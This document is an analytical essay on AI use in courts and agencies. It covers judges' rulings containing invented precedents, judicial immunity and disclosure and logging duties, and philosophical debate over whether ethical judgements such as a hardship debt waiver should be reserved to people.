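Section 34 of South Africa's constitution gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided in a fair public hearing before a court or another independent and impartial tribunal. Opperman would have found a breach of that right if the evidence had shown that "the true decision maker was a machine". This remark doesn't bind later courts, but Webber Wentzel believes it is the first statement by a South African judge that adjudication by machine would be unconstitutional.

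Opperman then decided the enforcement question again using real precedents, and reached the same result as the acting judge. Sheehan couldn't do this for Osman, because he had no power to decide whether the claim was too late. Where an appeal court has the power to decide the question itself, doing so is usually the better remedy. Opperman's ruling gave the father a decision based on real law, and the children didn't have to wait for another trial.

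### Discipline

Correcting a ruling doesn't hold the judge who issued it accountable. Opperman decided to send the acting judge's judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers. The body that disciplines judges can hear complaints about acting judges, but the constitution's procedure for removing judges covers only permanent ones, and an acting judge's term may end before an investigation does. Acting judges remain registered lawyers, so the Council can still investigate them after their terms end. Simply not reappointing the acting judge wouldn't put a finding on the public record or protect his future clients, Opperman points out.

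India's Supreme Court has also said that a trial court's reliance on fake precedents may be misconduct rather than a mere legal error, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing “AI-Generated Fake Judgments”, Terms It Misconduct* (2026). In the insolvency case, the court told India's bar council to draw up disciplinary principles for lawyers who cite fake precedents, but it ordered nothing similar for tribunal members.

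Two American federal judges answered less formally for AI errors in 2025. Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi each withdrew an order after litigants pointed out mistakes. When Senator Chuck Grassley asked what had happened, both judges explained themselves in letters to the head of the federal courts' administrative office (Neals, 2025; Wingate, 2025).

In both cases someone else in the judge's chambers had used the AI. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025) reports that an intern for Neals had done legal research with ChatGPT, and the order contained quotations that weren't in the cases it cited. Wingate's law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with drafting, and Wingate's order referred to parties and allegations that had nothing to do with the case. The ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use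 by staff members led to error-riddled* reports that Wingate said the order was an early draft his chambers had filed without the usual review. Reuters (2025) reported that Neals called the release of his draft "human error". Both judges tightened their review procedures.

Neals was right to call the failure human error, because an order can't harm anyone until a person releases it. Both judges took responsibility for their orders, corrected them and publicly explained what went wrong. But they gave that explanation only after a powerful senator asked for it, and most litigants could not get a senator to do the same for them.

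### Compensation

An American who loses money because of a judge's careless use of AI usually can't sue the judge. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, decided on 12 August 2026, a man claimed that a Nevada family judge, Mari Parlade, had relied entirely on AI to rule against him. He argued that a ruling made without human thought isn't a judicial act, so the immunity that protects judges from lawsuits shouldn't apply.

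The federal court dismissed his claim. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, quotes its reasoning. A judge loses immunity only by acting in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction" or by doing something that isn't judicial. To decide whether an act is judicial, courts consider:

- whether judges normally do it
- whether it happened in the judge's chambers
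- whether the dispute centred on a case before the judge
- whether it arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity

Issuing a ruling in a pending case is something judges do. None of the four factors concerns how the judge reached the ruling, so the allegation about AI made no difference.

Some headlines exaggerated the importance of this case. The court didn't decide whether Parlade had used AI or whether a judge may do so, and the evidence against her was very thin. According to FindLaw, Phillips had included a required phrase in his papers but not in capital letters, and he took her failure to notice it as proof that a machine had read them. Separately, a magistrate judge's *Order to Show Cause* in the US District Court for the District of Nevada required Phillips to show why the court shouldn't declare him a vexatious litigant.

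His case illustrates why immunity makes sense. If litigants could get around it just by alleging AI use, many disappointed ones would, and judges would have to spend their time defending themselves. Judges who are immune from damages must still correct their errors and can still be disciplined. But a person who spent $20,000 on lawyers to overturn a ruling based on an invented precedent may never get the money back.

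Agencies are easier to hold liable, as the Robodebt settlement showed, but suppliers are harder. Jeanniot said he had trusted in good faith that his tool was reliable, but the Quebec court ordered nothing against the tool's maker, which wasn't a party. A supplier can also reply that it told users in its terms to check the output.

England offers a possible model. According to India's Supreme Court, the solicitors' regulator there authorised an AI-driven law firm, Garfield Law, in 2025. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. A government could do something similar for courts and agencies. It could pay people like Nora directly for losses caused by AI errors, then recover the money from the supplier if the supplier's contract allowed. They wouldn't have to prove which person or company was at fault, and judges would keep their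 immunity.

### Whether a model's reasons can be the judge's

Nora is owed reasons as well as money, and an LLM can write fluent reasons. Sheehan's judgment quotes the legal scholar Richard Re, who argues that it matters, at least in part, whether "the deciding court itself" has justified a ruling, and not just whether someone could. A winning lawyer could often write an excellent justification, but it would be the lawyer's argument until the court adopted it.

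Re's point doesn't require judges to write every sentence. Many judges sign opinions that clerks drafted, and people still treat the reasons as the judge's own. If adopting a clerk's draft is enough to make its reasons the judge's, adopting an LLM's draft could be too.

But officials adopt reasons only if they rely on them, and finding nothing wrong with them isn't enough. Suppose an LLM's draft says that Nora and Paul were a couple because they kept a joint car loan, and Nora then proves that the bank had refused to split it. An official who had relied on the loan would reconsider the ruling, while one who had only signed the draft might ask the LLM for a different reason and leave the result alone. In that second case, the loan was never the official's reason, and Nora wasted her time rebutting it.

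It therefore matters whether the judge decides the case before the LLM starts drafting. A judge who tells a clerk the outcome and the grounds for it has supplied the reasons, even if the clerk writes the text, and a judge can instruct an LLM the same way. If the LLM proposes both the outcome and the grounds, the judge has to do much more to make them his or her own, such as checking the evidence behind each ground and considering what would follow if that ground failed.

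Having the judge decide before an LLM writes the reasons is the better order, but it still has a drawback. In *Baker* (1999), which Sheehan quotes, Canada's Supreme Court said that reasons show the parties that the decision-maker considered the relevant points, help them challenge the decision, and improve decisions because writing forces the decision-maker to think clearly. Reasons written by an LLM can do the first two if they accurately state the judge's grounds. But they don't make the judge work through the argument, which is how Sheehan thinks judges catch many of their own mistakes.

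### Finding out who decided

In all these cases except *Phillips*, false citations, quotations or facts in a ruling revealed the use of AI or raised suspicion of it. The parties, not the courts, found these errors. This way of detecting delegation is unreliable, and it will become less reliable as better models make fewer such errors.

Suppose judges hand over 1,000 rulings to LLMs, one in five contains an invented precedent, and the losing side checks half of the rulings. The courts will learn of 100 faulty rulings. If better models cut the rate to one in 100, the courts will learn of only five, although judges are delegating just as much. People could then mistake the drop in scandals for greater care by judges.

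False citations are also poor evidence of who made the decision. A judge who thinks carefully may still include them because of an unreliable research tool, while a judge may sign an AI draft unread that contains none. Ordinary use of AI usually leaves no visible trace. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) reports that 60% of 112 judges surveyed by Northwestern University researchers said they used at least one AI tool, and just over 22% used such tools weekly or daily.

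A litigant who suspects that a judge delegated a ruling to AI has almost no way to prove it. Webber Wentzel explains that South African courts presume judges honour their oath of office unless there is cogent evidence to the contrary, and that the secrecy of deliberations keeps the drafts that might contain such evidence from disclosure. Opperman had a list of confirmed, undisputed errors and still couldn't say what had caused them.

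One remedy is to make judges disclose their use of AI. Guidance in England and Wales says judges generally don't have to describe their preparatory work, and New Zealand's says they needn't disclose using a chatbot. But the Council of Europe's guidelines give parties a right to know which elements of a ruling AI assisted. South Africa may go further. Webber Wentzel cites media reports that an unpublished draft policy there would require judicial officers who relied on generative AI for any material contribution to disclose which tool they used and what it contributed.

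An obvious weakness of a duty to disclose is that the judges who delegate the most have the most to hide. Disclosure could also become a standard sentence at the end of every ruling, from which Nora would learn nothing. But the duty would make discipline easier, because it is much easier to prove that a judge falsely denied using an LLM than that a judge didn't think about a case. The duty should also cover clerks and interns. Otherwise judges like Neals and Wingate could sign truthful statements about their own work that left out what their staff had done.

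Logs would make it possible to check those statements. Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a clear record of how they use AI, partly for their own protection. A court's system could automatically save the model's version, the documents and instructions it received, its output and the judge's later changes. If Jeanniot had kept such a record, it could have shown whether he wrote his reasons before or after he used the tool.

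A log can't record what a judge thinks. It would show that a document was open for 20 minutes even if the judge never read it, and it would miss a chatbot used on a private phone. Routine access to the log would also expose deliberations that courts keep secret for good reason, and a supplier or ministry that held it could use it to monitor judges. A court could reduce these risks by holding the log under seal and letting an independent judge or disciplinary body open it only when someone produced specific grounds for suspicion.

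Agencies generally have less need for secrecy, so they could give claimants the relevant entries along with the decision. If the entries showed that nobody had opened the landlord's letter before signing, Nora would have strong evidence that the official hadn't considered her case, even if every citation in the decision was correct.

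## Whether ethical judgement should be reserved to people

With a complete log, one could prove that a machine decided how much of Nora's debt to waive, but not that it was wrong to let the machine decide. By that stage, it is settled that she is behind on the rent and that her mother has dementia. Someone still has to choose whether to forgive a fifth, half or all of the $2,100, which requires judging what is fair to Nora and to the people who did repay.

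Those who would keep this judgement for humans make three different claims, often without separating them:

- AI can't judge ethically.
- AI can judge ethically, but it does so worse than people.
- AI shouldn't make ethical judgements about people even if it makes them better.

If an LLM turned out to handle waivers extremely well, that would answer the objection that AI judges worse than people do, but not the objection that a machine should not decide such things at all.

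### What evidence bears on each claim

The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* argues that a computer could know moral facts only superficially, because people know that torture is wrong partly from having felt pain, and a computer hasn't felt any. No test of a system's answers could refute this, since the system might get every answer right and still lack the experience. But officials who have never missed a rent payment routinely decide waivers, so people also make ethical judgements without the relevant experience. The essay also accepts that computers wouldn't necessarily make morally worse decisions, so it needs a further reason to reserve those decisions to people.

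In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the Dartmouth philosopher Moor (1979) sets a lower standard. He takes deciding to mean examining the options, evaluating them and picking one, which a checkers program of his day did well enough to beat a champion. He argues that deciding need not be conscious, because drivers make complex decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. By that standard, an LLM that weighs Nora's arrears against the public's money and proposes waiving half has made a judgement, though perhaps a bad one.

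Researchers can test whether AI makes worse ethical judgements than people, and two studies from 2025 support different answers. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) asked Americans to rate ethical advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a New York Times column. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings measure how good the advice seems to readers, which is a weak guide to whether it is right.

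*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several LLMs with a representative American sample on realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. But they also had a stronger preference for doing nothing, and most of them leaned towards answering "no" however the question was put. The wording of the question could therefore decide Nora's case. A model would tend to answer "no" if asked whether the agency should waive her debt, so she would have to pay, but it would also tend to answer "no" if asked whether the agency should collect the debt, so she would not have to pay.

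Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, and neither compared an LLM with officials whose job is to decide waivers. Moor suggests a way to make that comparison. When standards are clear, as in picking winning horses, a decision-maker's record proves competence without any need to hear the reasons. Tasks such as grading essays have what he calls fuzzy standards and leave no clear record, so the evaluator has to examine the reasons. His example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended drugs for infections and could explain its recommendations. Experts found the recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases, although the experts sometimes disagreed with one another.

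Officials decide hardship waivers under vague standards. To test an LLM on these decisions, an agency could have experienced officials assess its reasons alongside their colleagues' without knowing which were which. The agency would also need to test whether hardship changes the LLM's decisions, because good scores on fixed rules don't show that it does.

Testing the claim that AI shouldn't judge even if it judges better would require evidence about what people lose when no human decides, rather than about how well AI judges. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) reports that criminal offenders told the psychologist Mandeep Dhami they would rather have a human judge than an algorithm, even knowing that the human might make more errors. Their view is worth more than a survey of bystanders because they have a great deal at stake. But the preference isn't universal. Ferrari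 and colleagues cite a study in which Black participants rated AI-assisted judging higher for legitimacy and fair procedure than White and Hispanic participants did. In experiments on perceived fairness, the preference for human judges also shrinks when the machine offers a hearing. Both kinds of preference are evidence of what people want, which may differ from what a government owes them.

### Weizenbaum's "ought" and Moor's reply

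Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, created the chatbot ELIZA in 1966 and was disturbed when its users believed it was intelligent. Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that some tasks are off limits to computers whatever they can do. Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, quotes the central passage, in which Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and may sometimes get them right. His argument goes roughly like this:

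1. Judging demands wisdom.
2. Nobody knows how to make a computer wise.
3. A computer without wisdom reaches even its correct decisions on a basis that no human being should accept.
4. So people ought not to let computers judge.

Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains the distinction behind the first two steps. Weizenbaum saw deciding as calculation, which can be programmed, and choosing as the product of judgement, which draws on emotion and other things that don't reduce to numbers.

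Moor disputes the third step. If the "basis" means the machine's internal workings, he grants that they differ from a person's but argues that the difference doesn't matter. A visiting doctor may treat a tribe's illnesses better than any of its members can, and a computer that never catches an infection may know a lot about treating one. If the basis means the reasons the machine gives, those could be excellent, and Weizenbaum hasn't shown that they must be bad.

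A defender of Weizenbaum could answer that reasons are easy to produce without understanding. ELIZA's users mistook a few programming tricks for understanding, and an LLM is far more convincing than ELIZA. That is a good argument for testing whether the stated reasons affect the result, but it doesn't justify Weizenbaum's "never". He wavers on that himself. He says the basis of a computer's decisions is "always and necessarily" unacceptable, but also that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", where "now" leaves room for a wiser machine later.

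Moor himself argues that a computer's competence at a given kind of decision is an empirical question, and that computers, like any other means, are worth using where they best serve human goals. He concludes that they may make any decision they prove good enough at, except the choice of basic goals and values and the priorities among them. He reserves that choice for people because there is nothing more basic to check it against.

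Moor rejects three stricter limits on what computers may decide. Computers might rightly make decisions that people want to make themselves, if the computers' diagnoses saved many lives. They might make decisions that people make better, if the work was dangerous or numbingly dull. They might even make decisions that nobody can override, if cars drove themselves safely and accidents rose sharply whenever a person took over. But Moor insists that people remain responsible for asking how a machine's competence has been demonstrated and why using it is better. He worried that economic pressure would stop them asking.

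### Setting the values first

Moor's exception works only if people can set the values and let a machine apply them. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, Deborah Johnson (2025) replies that this isn't possible, because values are intertwined with the computer's decisions.

The waiver supports her view. Under Australian law, hardship matters and debtors should normally repay, but the official decides how far Nora's hardship outweighs fairness to everyone else. That looks very much like setting a priority between two values. Read strictly, Moor's exception would reserve the whole waiver decision for a person, although he thought the exception would exclude computers from very little.

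Someone who agrees with Moor could try to defend the division by using examples. Parliament, or a panel it appointed, would decide 50 invented waiver cases and publish the amounts. A carer with no savings might have her whole debt forgiven, while a man with rent arrears and a well-off brother who has offered to help might have half of his forgiven. A machine would place each new case among the examples and refer it to a person if it resembled none of them.

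This would work for cases that fall clearly between two examples, and it would be more open than current practice, in which officials' values can be seen only in thousands of separate letters. The approach would be much less convincing if the machine learned from past waivers, because it would apply former officials' values, which nobody had debated. It also depends on the machine detecting that a case is new. Nora lives with a former partner who may or may not be sharing the cost of her mother's care. Deciding whether she is like the carer or like the man with the brother requires a judgement about what families owe one another.

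### A judge who could be in the defendant's place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, give a reason for human judges that doesn't depend on their being any good at it:

1. In a democracy, judging should be a form of self-rule, so whoever judges should also be exposed to judgement.
2. A juror who convicts someone today could be a defendant next year, but an AI system can't be prosecuted or punished in any sense that would matter to it.
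3. So there is a reason to keep human judges, whatever a machine's results.

Their main example is the criminal jury. They joke that the legal system will be ready for robot judges once it has robot defendants.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that human judges should be reversible in this way but thinks the ideal serves other ends, which a system of AI judges might achieve by different means. One such end might be restraint, since a ruler who can never be tried risks little by making trials cruel, and people sensibly insist that their judges live under the same law. A machine gains nothing from cruelty, and its designers can be made subject to its rulings.

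Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that restraint was only part of the point, and that a defendant is owed the attitude "there but for the grace of God" whatever it produces. Not everyone will find that persuasive. The argument is also stronger for juries than for the people who usually judge. A salaried official could in theory end up on benefits, with a former partner in the spare room, but many officials will never come close, and the law doesn't disqualify them. It is more plausible that, like Nora, they have a parent who may one day need care. If that is the sort of vulnerability that counts, it supports having a person decide the waiver much more than having a person check her payslips.

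### How the decision is reached

Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that people have reason to care about the way a decision is made as well as the result. Most people would want to choose their own spouse even if a government data analyst could choose better. He picks ground that ought to favour machines, which is the consistent application of existing law by appeal judges, and argues that something is lost even there:

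1. The rule of law respects people as agents who can weigh reasons and act on them.
2. Respecting them fully requires a judge who rules as the law directs because the law directs it, explains the ruling to them, and answers for it.
3. An AI system can't commit itself to the law or to a decision, so it can't answer for one.
4. So replacing the judge has a cost even if every ruling comes out the same.

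He borrows an illustration from Plato, in which a doctor for free citizens explains the illness and persuades the patient, while a doctor for slaves, who learned by imitation, hands out prescriptions in a hurry. His modern example is an image classifier that usually told wolves from huskies correctly, but did so by detecting snow in the picture rather than features of the animals. An LLM might similarly waive people's debts because they write good letters.

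One reply is that somebody always answers for the result, because people choose the system, train it and decide where to use it. Tasioulas agrees that this matters but says it is a different kind of responsibility from deciding a person's case. The head of an agency can answer to the public for a program that handles 100,000 debts, but that is different from an official being able to tell Nora, "I decided you should pay half, and this is why."

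Justice Kristina Stern of the New South Wales Court of Appeal raises a harder objection in *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2025). She points out that juries don't explain their verdicts, and nobody can check whether they followed the judge's directions, yet the public accepts them. She suspects that people are troubled by the absence of any human and moral framework in machines, not by the lack of explanation. Tasioulas can answer that a jury lets ordinary citizens share in judging one another, which partly makes up for its not giving reasons. But if that is what matters, his case rests much more on who decides than on the reasons they give.

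Stern also points out that the comparison may change where politicians influence the courts. The reasons judges publish there may not be their real ones, so litigants lose less by giving them up, although the same politicians could try to influence the algorithm.

Dignity also matters here. *AI in the Courtroom* interprets the European right to a fair trial as including protection from dehumanisation, such as not being heard or not receiving human empathy, and concludes that human judges should stay central to the process. Huq's observation that exposing your flaws to a powerful stranger can be humiliating counts against this conclusion, and Nora may share both concerns.

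Tasioulas doesn't say how much weight any of this should have against better results. It seems right to give it some. If a machine and an official would both waive half of Nora's debt, she has reason to prefer the official. But if the machine made half as many mistakes, it is far from clear that she would or should still prefer the official.

### Mercy and the power to depart from a rule

In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez later tied their argument to mercy, which they think comes more easily to a judge who could be in the defendant's place. They call mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture Brennan-Marquez gave that February, more cautiously says that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than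 justice, because justice gives people what they deserve, whereas mercy is undeserved and legal rules can't fully explain it. If a machine can only work out what rules or past cases call for, it can be just but not merciful.

Scholars disagree about whether a legal system should be merciful. Gray (2024), in *Mercy in Context*, lists critics such as Jeffrie Murphy, who called mercy a vice that grows out of "morally dangerous sentimentality", and Dan Markel, who thought it unfair to both victim and offender. Its defenders include Martha Nussbaum and Antony Duff.

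Those who would reserve mercy to human judges have to explain whether mercy responds to reasons. Tasioulas thinks it responds to reasons such as remorse or illness, and notes that sentencing guidelines already treat repentance as a ground for leniency. But a machine could presumably learn to recognise those reasons. If mercy instead responds to no reason at all, it is hard to tell apart from favouritism. The best reply is that some reasons permit leniency without requiring it, and that mercy is a gift from someone who was free to withhold it. It seems true that a program that outputs "waive 50%" hasn't given anyone a gift, though this may matter little to a debtor who can now pay her rent.

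Most of what Nora is asking for falls within the law and isn't a plea for mercy, because the statute requires the official to consider special circumstances. The argument from mercy fits a judge who pities a guilty man better than an official applying a hardship clause.

Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, lists six things people want from a judge. He thinks AI already does well on accuracy, fidelity to the law, disinterestedness, emotional discipline and speed, and often does better than judges. He says it lacks the sixth, conscience, which he defines as the capacity to see that a legally correct result is unacceptable and look for a lawful way to avoid it. He argues that because AI feels no discomfort, nothing will prompt it to look for one.

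Ehrlich, who argues appeals in California, acknowledges that judges mostly exercise conscience quietly, by finding an ambiguity or distinguishing a precedent, and that litigants can't predict which judge will do it. Judges who exercise it openly risk disciplinary proceedings. California's judicial disciplinary body started proceedings against Justice Anthony Kline after he refused, in a 1997 dissent, to follow a precedent he thought destructive.

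Noticing an injustice probably doesn't require a feeling, either. In every case, a court could also ask the LLM whether a reasonable person would find the result shocking. If the answer is yes, the case would go to a judge, who would still decide whether to depart from the rule. The LLM would miss some cases, as tired judges do. Ehrlich expects lawyers to flag such cases, and to learn how to tell a judge that a confidently worded AI draft has missed something. Nora has no lawyer, so an automatic flag might help her more than it helps Ehrlich's clients.

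### Who settles contested values

People disagree about how much hardship should cancel a public debt, and no expert can look up the answer. The democratic argument is that a community should settle such disagreements through people it can appoint, question and remove. On this view, an AI system shouldn't settle them, because a community can't appoint, question or remove it in the ordinary sense.

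A sceptic will point out that the public can't easily remove judges either. American federal judges serve for life so that voters and politicians can't punish them for unpopular rulings. Nobody elected the official who handles Nora's waiver. A legislature could switch off a program by passing a law, which is much easier than impeaching a judge.

But a legislature can control a program's values only if it knows what they are. Ehrlich suggests that Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok might analyse the same case differently because Grok was trained on Elon Musk's posts. A harsh model would also set the whole country's policy on hardship, possibly without anyone deciding to change it.

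Driving a car, Moor's example, is a task whose purpose nearly everyone agrees on, whereas governing a society means choosing between purposes that people disagree about. Adjudication can be either. Waiving part of one debt is a task, but deciding whether to waive 100,000 debts under a standard as open as "special circumstances" is a way of governing.

### Unequal treatment and cases nobody hears

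Those who would let machines make ethical judgements can also argue on ethical grounds that like cases should be treated alike, that people often fail to do this, and that a machine could do better, so insisting on human judgement prolongs an injustice. Tasioulas reports a study of American asylum cases, allocated to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise". It includes differences between one judge's good and bad days, differences in how severe judges are overall, and differences in which people each judge treats more severely.

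All of these can affect waiver decisions. If one official would forgive Nora's whole debt and another only a fifth of it, whether she still owes $1,680 or nothing depends on which official handles her case.

Tasioulas answers that departing from a rule isn't noise when there is a good reason for it and the decider reliably spots such reasons. Judging by the asylum figures, many deciders don't. A better answer is that a machine can be consistently wrong, and Lopes (2025) denies that human and artificial bias are equally problematic. Sunstein's promise that an algorithm gives the same answer in January and June also holds for a fixed formula more than for LLMs, some of which have changed their answers when researchers repeated the question. The argument from consistency is therefore strong against leaving each waiver to one unsupervised official, but weaker in favour of an LLM, because requiring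 two officials to agree would also reduce variation between officials, at roughly double the cost.

The other ethical argument is based on cost. A human judge's understanding does nothing for someone whose case never reaches a judge. Tasioulas cites research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that only 46% of the world's population lives under the protection of the law. If the choice is between a decent machine and no decision, the machine is better, and refusing it for the sake of dignity harms people who get no hearing in order to uphold a principle that mainly benefits those who do.

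Plato's example of the two doctors is an uncomfortable reply to this. The slaves got quick, cheap treatment, but the arrangement was still an insult because free citizens kept the better kind for themselves. A country that gave benefit claimants a machine and companies a judge would be doing something similar. This is a strong objection to making the division permanent, but a much weaker reason to make claimants wait for a decision until there are enough good judges.

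### The hardship waiver

In Nora's case, the arguments for a human decider apply mainly to refusals. Someone the agency turns down needs an official who will answer for the decision and could imagine being in her place, while someone whose debt it forgives in full has little need of one. An agency could therefore let a machine grant full waivers but not refuse or reduce them.

Suppose 1,000 people ask for a waiver and an official needs an hour for each. If the machine grants 400 in full, officials spend 600 hours instead of 1,000, and a person still reads the file before any part of a request is refused. Officials could spend the time saved on people like Nora, who may not know that waivers exist. The machine could find them by checking every debt for signs of hardship before the agency sends a demand.

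The public bears the risk of this arrangement. If 40 of the 400 grants were wrong and the average debt was $2,100, the agency would lose $84,000 it should have collected, and people who had struggled to repay could fairly complain. Accepting that loss is a value judgement that a minister could defend in Parliament. Officials would also know that the machine had granted none of the cases that reached them, which might make them stricter. Mixing in 50 unmarked cases, chosen at random from those the machine would have granted, would reduce that effect and show how often officials disagreed with it.

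The official who opened Nora's file would then have to weigh her mother's dementia, the arrears and the people who repaid, with no recommendation on the screen. Another official might choose a different amount, but Nora could ask this one why she had to pay half, and the official would have to give her a reason.
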